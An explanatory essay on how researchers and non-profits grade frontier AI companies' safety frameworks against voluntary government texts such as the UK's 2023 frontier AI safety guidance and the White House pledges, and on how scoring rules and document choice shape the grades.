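# How voluntary government guidance becomes a benchmark for grading AI companies

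## Who grades AI companies, and which government documents do they use?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle severe risks. Since 2023, outside research groups and campaign organisations have scored these policies and published the results. Some of these raters write their own criteria, while others take them from non-binding government documents.

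The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is the clearest example of a government document used to grade AI companies ("frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models). The government released it on 27 October 2023, five days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, and presented it as a snapshot of promising ideas. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices in the document and used them to give each of six companies a percentage score.

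### What a safety framework contains

Much of the grading concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and over half of the announcements were made in 2025. The frameworks mainly address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

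*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts, in the order a company would use them.

In the first step, risk identification, the company works out how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and picks the scenarios that worry it most, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

In risk assessment, the company turns each scenario into something it can test for, usually a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 could. The company then runs evaluations to see whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting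 close.

The third part, risk mitigation, sets out the safeguards that must be in place at each threshold. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others limit what users can do with the model, by filtering inputs and outputs or monitoring use. Many frameworks also name conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model.

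Risk governance covers who makes these decisions, who checks them, and what governments and the public get to hear.

Not every framework has all of these elements. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compared twelve of them in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve had safeguards on deployment and some provision for accountability, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

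### Why outsiders grade the frameworks

The basic case for an outside check is that there is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own limit and then judges whether it has stayed within it. Alaga and colleagues give more specific reasons. Graders may find gaps that the company missed. Regulators may one day have to judge frameworks, so somebody needs to develop the skill beforehand. (California and the European Union have since written frameworks into their rules.) Most people cannot evaluate a technical policy for themselves, so a company can engage in "safety washing" by making its framework sound better than it is.

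They also hope for a race to the top, in which companies improve their frameworks to avoid a poor grade or to look best in class. They expect this especially where the grades are public and people regard the grading as legitimate. Legitimacy matters because a company that dislikes its grade can dispute the criteria, and criteria that a government wrote are harder to dispute.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that once one company has committed to a measure, such as bringing in third-party auditors, its rivals have more trouble claiming that the measure is impractical. They also acknowledge that a framework records what a company has promised on paper, and that its actual practice may be better or worse. This limit applies to every grade based on such a framework.

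A rubric is the set of criteria, scoring rules and weights that a rater uses to produce a grade. An indicator is a single item in the rubric that the rater scores separately, such as whether the company offers bounties to outsiders who find vulnerabilities in its systems. A rubric may contain a few dozen indicators. METR's comparison has no rubric. It records which elements each policy includes and quotes the relevant passages, but it doesn't grade the companies.

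### Soft law, and the documents that matter

Governments and other public bodies issue or broker many rules, guidelines and pledges, known as soft law, that companies can ignore without legal penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can therefore decline to take part. It can also say it is taking part but do nothing, follow only some of the government's recommendations, or follow them in a way that nobody outside the company can verify. But soft law also leaves companies room to try different approaches, and it can be used across countries with different legal systems.

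For grading, it helps to separate soft law by the company's relationship to the text.

**Some documents are guidance addressed to companies**, in which a public body gives advice that the companies need not have agreed to. The UK's *Emerging processes* covers nine areas, from testing models to securing their weights. The government wrote it for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge and for people trying to make sense of those companies' policies. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, which includes a bank with a credit-scoring model as well as OpenAI. The G7 group of large democracies produced a code of conduct through its Hiroshima Process. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Hiroshima Process International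 Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions and describes itself as voluntary guidance. The European Commission's page, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), dates the code to 30 October 2023, three days after the UK document.

**Pledges that companies sign.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The next administration revoked President Biden's later executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' pledges. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) began with 16 signatories, and four more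 have joined since. The signatories' promises included publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This is a large part of why there are now so many frameworks to grade. When Alaga and colleagues wrote in 2024, only four companies had one.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help companies meet their binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies may legally decline to sign, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find its own way to meet the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

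| Date | Document | Issuer | Addressees | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI | Guidance for voluntary use; under revision in 2026 |
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | White House | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Signed pledge, no penalties |
| 27 October 2023 | *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | UK government | A very small number of frontier AI companies | Guidance, with no duty to follow it |
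| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | Voluntary guidance, open to endorsement |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and Republic of Korea governments | 16 companies at first, 20 later | Signed pledge, no penalties |
| 10 July 2025 | General-purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |

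The boundaries between these groups are not always clear in practice. The G7 code is guidance, but it invites organisations to endorse it, and several of its clauses are worded as promises ("organizations commit to"). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a pledge, but the UK government's web page for it is labelled "Guidance".

The documents also overlap heavily in content. The UK government noted that many leading companies had already committed in July 2023, the month of the White House pledges, to six of the nine areas in its guidance. The Seoul signatories then affirmed much the same list, including adversarial testing of models, sharing information, protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labelling AI-generated content. A rater who takes criteria from one of these texts will therefore end up with many of the criteria found in the others.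 The texts do differ in their level of detail and in whether the companies ever agreed to them.

### The main raters

Of the six documents, only the UK guidance and the White House pledges have supplied the raters introduced here with most or all of a set of criteria.

In the review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers scored Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on the UK practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published the review. All six companies had published safety policies on the same day as the guidance, at the request of the British technology minister, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The reviewers thus had policies to score and guidance that looked like criteria for scoring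 them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined a single company's policy in more depth. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compares Anthropic's policy with the part of the UK guidance on "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what protections a company will add as its models grow more capable. The paper critiques the policy and makes recommendations. It also goes beyond the guidance in places. For example, IAPS looked at the maximum frequency other industries tolerate for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, and suggested that Anthropic consider those figures when setting its thresholds.

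Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, used the White House pledges to score all 16 signatories. They broke the eight pledges into 30 indicators and took each indicator's wording verbatim from the text.

Other raters start from expert judgement. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a rubric by Alaga and colleagues with seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A to F. The rubric is a proposal for others to use, and the paper grades unnamed frameworks only to illustrate the method. The criteria are broad qualities such as credibility, robustness and transparency, but they are grouped under three headings that roughly match the three outcomes in the Seoul commitments, so the rubric has some connection to the government text.

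SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced the study by Stelling and colleagues, which assesses twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries with decades of experience managing the risk of disaster, such as aviation and nuclear power. The team published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and its reasoning for each one.

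The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of independent experts gives companies letter grades. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Only four indicators concern safety frameworks, and the rest cover topics such as whistleblower protection, military use, and performance on safety benchmarks.

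The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index combines both approaches. It takes the four framework indicators from SaferAI but leaves the scoring to its own panel of seven. Three indicators cover participation in voluntary government schemes: whether the company reports under the G7 process, whether it has signed the EU code, and how it stands on the Seoul commitments. The grading sheets also list which provisions of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois are relevant to each domain. FLI describes that mapping as context only and does not use it to set the grading thresholds. Each panelist decides how much weight to give each indicator, so signing a government pledge may affect one panelist's grade much more than another's.

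## How is a guidance document turned into a score?

The UK government's *Emerging processes* has no points, weights or pass mark, so anyone who uses it to grade companies has to decide what counts as one criterion, how to score it and how to combine the scores. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues made these decisions in October 2023, and IAPS made them very differently five months later.

### What the government said about its guidance

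Several statements in the document count against using it for grading. The UK government called it a "potential menu" and told readers not to treat it as "government policy that must be enacted". It said that it was not recommending any particular combination of practices, that their order did not reflect their importance, and that companies would be best placed to decide which ones applied to them. It also expected that some practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable, and acknowledged that the list left out valuable measures nobody had considered yet.

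Some companies were already following some of the practices on the list, while academics and civil society groups were still considering others. A company could therefore fall short by not doing something that none of its competitors did either.

Other statements support the raters. The government wanted to help people "understand, interpret and compare" companies' safety policies, and it offered the document as a guide to "what good policy might look like". Comparing policies is most of what a rater does. On the page that collects the companies' answers, the UK government explains that it asked them to describe their policies in the same nine areas that the guidance covers, so a scorer could read a company's answer on, say, vulnerability reporting next to the government's chapter on it.

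In the press notice that accompanied the guidance, the UK government said it wanted to encourage the sharing of "best practice", and it quoted an expert from BCS, a British professional body for computing, who said the practices set "a new bar". But the government also said in the notice that best practices for safety "have not yet been established" in frontier AI development. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe the document as 42 best practice policies that companies "should be following", whereas the government had only invited companies to consider the practices in whatever way suited the risks of their models.

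### How the Leverhulme team scored six companies

The guidance contains 42 numbered practices, spread unevenly over nine chapters. Each practice has a heading, such as "Establish a vulnerability management process", and usually several paragraphs of detail. The team at the Leverhulme Centre used these practices as its indicators.

| Chapter of the guidance | Practices | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
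| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | 14 |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model as an adversary would) | 4 | 8 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | 6 |
| Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | 16 |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | 6 |
| Research on risks posed by AI | 4 | 8 |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | 12 |
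| Data input controls and audits | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **42** | **84** |

The scorers then read each company's published policy and gave it 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met, and 0 for each it failed to meet. With six companies, this came to 252 scores. The 15 scorers included specialists in forecasting, alignment and the security of language models. They assigned scores independently, and at least two people checked each score. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues based this process on expert elicitation methods, in which specialists first make their own judgements and then discuss them. They do not report how often the scorers agreed before any discussion.

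Finally, the team added up each company's points and divided the total by 84. It gave an A for 90% or more, a B for 80–90%, a C for 70–80%, a D for 60–70%, an E for 50–60% and an F for anything lower. Applying those bands to the six scores gives the letters below.

| Company | Score | Letter | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data controls: it wrote about user data and not about training data in general |
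| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling: it was still preparing its policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling: it had not yet published its policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting: it did not mention model cards (short public descriptions of a model) or commit to third-party audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, and prevention of misuse |

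Much of the difference between Anthropic's score and those of the next three companies came from its published policy on capability scaling, which none of the other five companies had. In its answer to the government, Anthropic could cite the policy's promise to pause scaling or delay deployment if the company could not follow its own safety procedures. METR's December 2025 list includes frameworks from all six companies, so the main reason three of them lost points no longer applies.

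A company can also score 0 simply because it did not describe a practice. Anthropic lost points on training data because the reviewers thought it had misunderstood what the government was asking about. It may or may not have been auditing that data at the time.

Meta was also graded on practices that it could not follow. It releases the weights of many of its models, so other people can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. The government wrote its chapter on misuse for models that users can reach only through the company's own systems, and it noted that many of the measures are unavailable to companies that release weights. A company can skip the items on a menu that don't apply to it, but the scale of 0 to 2 has no "not applicable" option, so these practices still counted towards the 84 points.

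There is a reasonable case for scoring Meta this way, because a safety score should arguably be lower if releasing the weights makes misuse harder to prevent. But the government had left open whether the risks of releasing weights outweigh the benefits. It warned that a company cannot recall a model once it has released the weights, and also said that openness might in some cases be worth the risks. Under the scoring rule, openness lowered a company's score, at least for the practices in that chapter.

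No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or of preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, though the reviewers suspected that it was worded too vaguely to be a real test.

### How the scoring rules change the grade

One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points. If the totals were whole numbers, Anthropic had 69 points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 63 each, OpenAI 62, Amazon 49 and Meta 40. That puts OpenAI one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the difference between "meets" and "maybe meets" on one of the 42 practices. Anthropic would have received a C with two fewer points, and Meta an E with two more. A few close calls are much less likely to explain the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Amazon.

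The rules for turning judgements into points can matter as much as the judgements. Suppose a company meets 30 practices, may meet 8 and fails 4. It gets two points for each practice it meets and one for each it may meet, for a total of 68 out of 84. The table shows what happens to this invented company's grade if the scorers keep every judgement but change a rule.

| Rule | Points | Score | Letter |
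|---|---|---|---|
| The Leverhulme rule, with 1 point for "maybe" | 68 of 84 | 81% | B |
| Count "maybe" as failure | 60 of 84 | 71% | C |
| Count "maybe" as success | 76 of 84 | 90% | A |
| Leave out five practices that every company meets | 58 of 74 | 78% | C |

The case for leaving out the five practices is that they don't help distinguish the companies. Removing them takes the same 10 points from every company, so the ranking stays the same and only the percentages and letter grades change. Keeping them makes all the companies look somewhat better than they would on the practices in dispute.

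Changing the value of "maybe" can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second company meets 33 practices, may meet 1 and fails 8. Under the Leverhulme rule it scores 67 points, and the first company scores 68. If "maybe" counts as failure, the second company leads 66 to 60. The ranking depends on whether a vague or partial statement deserves half the credit of a clear one. The guidance doesn't address this because the government did not expect anyone to add up the practices.

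Every practice is worth the same 2 points, so a chapter's weight depends on how many practices the government divided it into. Security controls account for 19% of the total, and model reporting and information sharing for 7%. A company earns as much for exploring databases of AI-generated content as for preparing to pause development of a dangerous model. The government said that the practices were in no order of importance, but it did not say that they were equally important.

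One alternative is to give each of the nine chapters the same weight. Under the Leverhulme rule, a company that met everything except the security chapter would score 81%, and one that met everything except the vulnerability reporting chapter would score 93%. With equal weights, both would score 89%, so the first would keep its B and the second would drop from an A to a B.

Giving each practice equal points is still defensible for a quick exercise. The rule is easy to understand, and any other weighting would have required the team to decide which parts of the government's text mattered most. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and published it within days of the guidance. They also asked for criticism of the method and made the spreadsheet public so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed. But the letter grades look more precise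 than the method allows, especially for companies within a few points of each other or of a grade boundary.

### How IAPS chose its criteria

IAPS published its study of Anthropic's policy on 11 March 2024. The four researchers wanted more detail than a review of all 42 practices could give, so they worked with what they call sub-recommendations, the instructions in the paragraphs below the headings. For example, one heading in the chapter on capability scaling tells companies to prepare to pause development or deployment. The corresponding sub-recommendation specifies that they should prepare to pause training runs, or reduce access to models already in use, if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards are in place.

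IAPS counted 27 sub-recommendations in the chapter. The government numbered only the headings, so another reader might divide the paragraphs differently and get a slightly different total.

To shorten the list, each researcher independently picked six sub-recommendations that seemed essential, meaning that any scaling policy without them would not significantly reduce catastrophic risk. The researchers then compared their choices, discussed the substantive disagreements and kept the eight items that at least half of them considered essential. IAPS combined the two items on risk thresholds, so the final analysis has seven parts.

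These are not the same seven as the numbered headings in the chapter. Set against the headings, the IAPS selection looks like this:

| Heading in the government's chapter | What IAPS selected from it |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | Rigorous assessment processes; monitoring during development and after deployment |
| 2. Risk thresholds | Setting and refining thresholds, and making them testable (two items treated as one) |
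| 3. Mitigations at each threshold | Going ahead only if the mitigations are in place; telling governments when a model reaches a threshold |
| 4. Adapting mitigations to each stage of deployment | Nothing |
| 5. Preparing to pause | Preparing to pause training or reduce access |
| 6. Sharing details with governments and other companies | Nothing |
| 7. Internal accountability and external verification | Ways for outsiders to verify that the company follows its policy |

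IAPS dropped two of the headings and took two criteria from each of two others. Its researchers used much more judgement than the Leverhulme team, because they decided which parts of the guidance mattered. They were open about the test they used to choose, and it suits a policy meant to prevent catastrophes. A group more concerned with discrimination or privacy could have started from the same 27 items and chosen a different set. IAPS notes that it did not explicitly consider risks other than safety and security risks from advanced models.

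### What the IAPS study found without scores

IAPS gave Anthropic's policy a mixed review, written in prose. It approved of combining forecasts of what future models might do with tests of current ones, but warned that such tests often show only examples of a model's dangerous abilities, not their upper limit. It found the monitoring fairly strong during training, for which Anthropic promised evaluations every three months and after each fourfold increase in computing power. After deployment, the policy seemed to rely on automated detection alone.

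IAPS's sharpest criticism was of the thresholds Anthropic used to sort its models into AI Safety Levels, tiers of increasing danger loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would reach the third level if, for instance, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. IAPS objected that experts could easily disagree about whether a given model had done so.

IAPS also wanted outside auditors to check evaluation results from the third level onward, while Anthropic's policy introduced them only at the fourth. IAPS found just one passage about informing governments, which said that Anthropic would consult them before loosening its own restrictions in an extreme emergency. But it considered the commitment to pause a model for other companies.

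The Leverhulme review had found that Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling. That assessment and the one by IAPS can both be right, because they are based on different levels of detail in the same text. A company that has written down some risk thresholds could reasonably receive the 2 points for the heading "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds'". Below that heading, however, the UK government suggests thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. IAPS found that Anthropic's policy fell short of this, which a total out of 84 can't show.

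Readers of the IAPS study's prose assessment learn what Anthropic should change, but they can't tell whether its policy was better or worse than OpenAI's, or how much it later improved. A score makes such comparisons easy, including some that the underlying judgements may not support.

Both kinds of assessment also go out of date when a company rewrites its policy. For example, IAPS recommended Anthropic's pause commitment to other companies, but Anthropic has since dropped it, as Semafor reported. The change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

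### Why one text gives 42, 27 or 7 criteria

The 42 criteria are the headings of the whole document, the 27 are the individual instructions in one chapter, and the seven are the ones IAPS kept as essential. Alaga and colleagues also refer to seven practices for capability scaling, but they mean the government's seven headings.

The choice affects how much each safeguard counts. Preparing to pause is one of 42 criteria in the Leverhulme review, or 2.4% of the score. It would have been worth 3.7% in the IAPS assessment if IAPS had weighted all 27 sub-recommendations equally, and 14% if it had weighted its final seven criteria equally. Telling the government that a model has reached a risk threshold is one of those seven criteria, but it has no score of its own in the Leverhulme review because the government put that instruction in the text below a heading about mitigations. The phrase "assessed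 against the UK guidance" therefore doesn't show which parts of the guidance counted toward a company's score, or how much.

Raters who return to the document now must also decide whether to use it at all. The UK government expected to update it regularly, but its web page lists no changes since 27 October 2023. A more recent overview, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), draws on work by companies, governments and researchers and has three areas instead of nine: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Buhl was also one of the four researchers behind the IAPS study. A rubric built from the newer overview would start from different headings, and watermarking and training data would no longer earn points just because the government gave each its own chapter.

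## Why do raters use government documents instead of their own judgement?

The raters who graded companies against the UK guidance included AI safety specialists who could have written their own criteria. They say fairly little about why they didn't. IAPS explains in half a sentence that the UK text was the most detailed guidance on capability scaling then available from "an authoritative source". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hardly argue for their choice. They considered whether the companies met the practices to be the "natural question" once the guidance and the companies' policies were both public.

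Wang and colleagues had less choice. They wanted to know whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, and nobody can find that out with a different set of criteria. They kept to the pledges' exact wording "to maximize fidelity". (The companies' consent to the text is a separate argument for using it.)

Two other university teams used government texts in 2023, and both hoped to influence future rules. On 14 June the European Parliament adopted its draft of the EU's AI Act. The next day a Stanford team published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten developers of large models. The team wanted to show lawmakers what the Act would change, and where its wording was too loose or did not go far enough. A Berkeley team adapted NIST's framework for developers of general-purpose models. *Can We Manage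 the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how they tried out their version on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They wanted standards of this kind to become mandatory.

Raters would readily give any of these reasons in public. A less flattering possibility is that they rely on a government's standing because they have little of their own. This is an inference about their motives, but research on how organisations gain acceptance makes it plausible.

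### Borrowing a government's standing

Borrowed legitimacy is the acceptance that a grade gains because its criteria come from a public authority and not from the rater. Studies of it usually start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, drops the word "desirable". The change suits raters, because a rater needs companies and the public to accept that it may reasonably grade those companies, even if the companies don't admire it.

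*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy, and a government text could help a small non-profit with each. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's self-interest, and the officials who wrote the UK guidance could obviously use a study of whether companies followed it. Moral legitimacy depends on approval, and many people accept that a government may tell companies how to behave but would not accept this from a think tank. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand and to take for granted. Anyone can understand the claim that a company isn't doing what the government recommended, whereas a rater with its own rubric first has to explain why it chose those measures over others.

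Deephouse and colleagues make a related distinction between conforming to standards that people already accept and trying to establish new ones, which is more radical. A rater who uses the UK guidance is doing something close to conforming. Deephouse and colleagues also cite research on non-profits in Toronto, which found that endorsements and ties to other organisations improved an organisation's chances of survival. This is only indirect support, because endorsers choose whom to endorse, while anyone can quote a ministry's text without asking.

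Using a government document can make a rating look official in news coverage. The Stanford team wrote its own scoring scale for every requirement, but the headline of Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) would lead a reader to think the models had failed the EU's own test. The same results would probably have made a weaker headline if presented as the opinion of four researchers.

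Using a government's criteria gives a rater only limited protection, because a company that accepts the criteria can still object that the rater misread its policy. Also, none of these grading exercises tested whether companies or the public accept a grade more readily when its criteria come from a government.

The effect should also weaken when the government changes. Wang and colleagues gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before the administration that had brokered the pledges left office. The pledges remained in place, but by the time the study appeared in 2025, a company with a poor grade probably had less reason to worry about the White House's opinion.

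The draft AI Act, by contrast, lost its authority because lawmakers replaced it. By December 2023 several EU countries were trying to weaken or remove its rules for the largest models, according to Barrett and colleagues. The final law came into force on 1 August 2024. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), published that day, compares the law's requirements with the earlier proposals. The page with the 2023 scores now carries a warning that they describe only the situation in June of that year.

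Yet the draft had stronger democratic backing than the texts that other raters used. The Parliament adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, while no legislature voted on the UK guidance or the White House pledges. Someone who thinks elected representatives should decide what society asks of AI companies has little reason to treat the UK department's list of practices as more than expert advice, which adds detail to a grade but little moral legitimacy.

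### Fixed rules and the fear of looking biased

Raters may also want to avoid being accused of picking criteria to suit their own views. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that people in public life rely heavily on numbers and explicit rules, more from weakness than from confidence. Officials without an electoral mandate are vulnerable to accusations of bias, and a decision made by a fixed rule at least looks fair. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter argues that all sciences depend on skill, trust and unwritten understandings, and that it is usually weaker or politically exposed fields that try to replace these with explicit rules.

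One of his cases is American accounting. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants wanted to interpret companies' finances for the public because the figures alone could mislead. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. An auditor who suspects that a client is close to bankruptcy therefore doesn't normally publish that opinion with a balance sheet that looks healthy.

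Another case is a dam on the Kings River in California that both the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build. Each agency had its own method for weighing costs and benefits, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. The open fight lasted more than a decade and convinced people that the agencies needed a single method.

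Raters who write their own rubrics are in a similar position to the two agencies. A company can cite whichever grade it prefers, and no rater has the authority to settle the disagreement. An outside text gives raters something to agree on. It also has the drawback the accountants warned about, as when the Leverhulme team gave all six companies points for a practice it suspected was too vague to test anything.

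Porter's account doesn't explain the whole pattern, at least in this small group. It implies that the raters with the least standing would rely most on other people's rules, but researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard used government texts, while SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly did not. Those two turned to other sources of outside authority, SaferAI to the practices of older industries and the Future of Life Institute to its expert panel.

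A government document also reflects somebody's judgement. British officials decided which practices belonged in the UK guidance, and its chapter on capability scaling follows an approach that Anthropic had adopted about a month earlier. That policy then helped Anthropic come top in the Leverhulme review. The officials may have included the approach because they thought it was a good idea, but including it means the guidance is not neutral between Anthropic and its competitors.

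Using a government document gives the rater some distance from its own preferences. Because the list existed before the scores, the rater can't quietly add a criterion to embarrass a particular company. This distance can be small, because the same people sometimes work on both ratings and government policy. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both the draft-Act study and the White House study. According to the acknowledgements in Wang and colleagues, Bommasani has also been involved in the EU's code of practice, work they describe as unrelated to the study, and Klyman later went to work in government.

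### Saved effort, comparison and practice for regulators

Using a ready-made list saves time. The Leverhulme team published its grades within days, which it could hardly have done if 15 people had first had to agree on 42 criteria.

A government document spares raters the argument over what to measure, but much of the work remains, because they still have to turn a list of duties into a rubric. The draft AI Act stated its obligations in general terms, so Bommasani and colleagues had to write a five-point scale for each requirement they scored. They acknowledge that "our rubrics come from our expertise". Wang and colleagues had to devise a test for each of their indicators and then make 480 separate decisions.

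A shared text also makes it easier for raters to compare their findings with other people's. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original White House signatories how they had acted on each pledge, and six replied. Wang and colleagues could check their scores against her article pledge by pledge, and found that the two largely agreed. Companies also organise their own evidence by pledge. At least eight signatories published material about the pledges, and Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. A rater who uses unfamiliar criteria has to search for evidence in documents that the companies organised differently.

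These comparisons work only between scores based on the same document. Nobody can say whether 20 out of 48 on the draft AI Act is better or worse than 40 out of 84 on the UK guidance.

Some raters also want to prepare for regulation, as Alaga and colleagues recommend. The Stanford study illustrates what regulators might learn from such practice. The draft Act required developers to describe their model's performance but did not specify which aspects, and the team proposed accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. The team also checked whether compliance was realistic. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 points out of 48, so between them the two organisations were already doing most of what the team measured. The team concluded that enforcement agencies would need staff with technical expertise.

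Practice on a draft has limits, and Bommasani and colleagues say their reading of it was not real statutory interpretation. I still think this is the most convincing practical reason, because a group that invents its own criteria learns much less about whether officials' wording works.

### Where judgement comes back

The main objection is that raters still use their own judgement to choose the document, select items from it, decide what counts as evidence and set the weights.

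| Decision | Bommasani and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The European Parliament's draft AI Act | NIST's general framework, which the team adapted | The White House pledges |
| Items | 12 of 22 requirements | Nine practices that the team considered the minimum | 30 excerpts from eight pledges |
| Evidence | Public information, scored from 0 to 4 | Public information, rated high, medium, low or unclear | The companies' own publications, scored 0 or 1 |
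| Weights | 4 points for each requirement | A separate rating for each practice | 1 point for each excerpt |

The choice of document can matter more than anything the rater does afterwards. Axios reported that Anthropic got 7 of 48 points, about 15%, in Stanford's draft-Act study. Four months later it got 82% in the Leverhulme review. Some of the difference reflects a real change, since Anthropic had published its scaling policy in the meantime. But the two documents also cover different things. Many of the requirements in the Stanford study were about disclosure, including of copyrighted training data, computing power and energy use, while the UK guidance has chapters on capability scaling and security.

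The two texts even reward opposite choices about openness. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, got 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources under the draft Act, whereas Meta lost points for openness under the UK guidance.

The choice of document matters less when the documents overlap. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all scored above Amazon and Meta on both the UK guidance and the White House pledges, although the order within the top four changed.

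The choice of requirements affects how demanding the test is. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly kept only those they could assess from public information, but this removed a few of the most substantive ones. They acknowledge that their scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be.

Raters who copy a government document word for word still decide how many points each sentence is worth. Wang and colleagues took every word of their indicators from the White House pledges. One sentence in the pledges commits companies to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and working to manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues made four indicators from that sentence, leaving out the clause about managing risks. They made two from another sentence, about sharing information with companies and governments.

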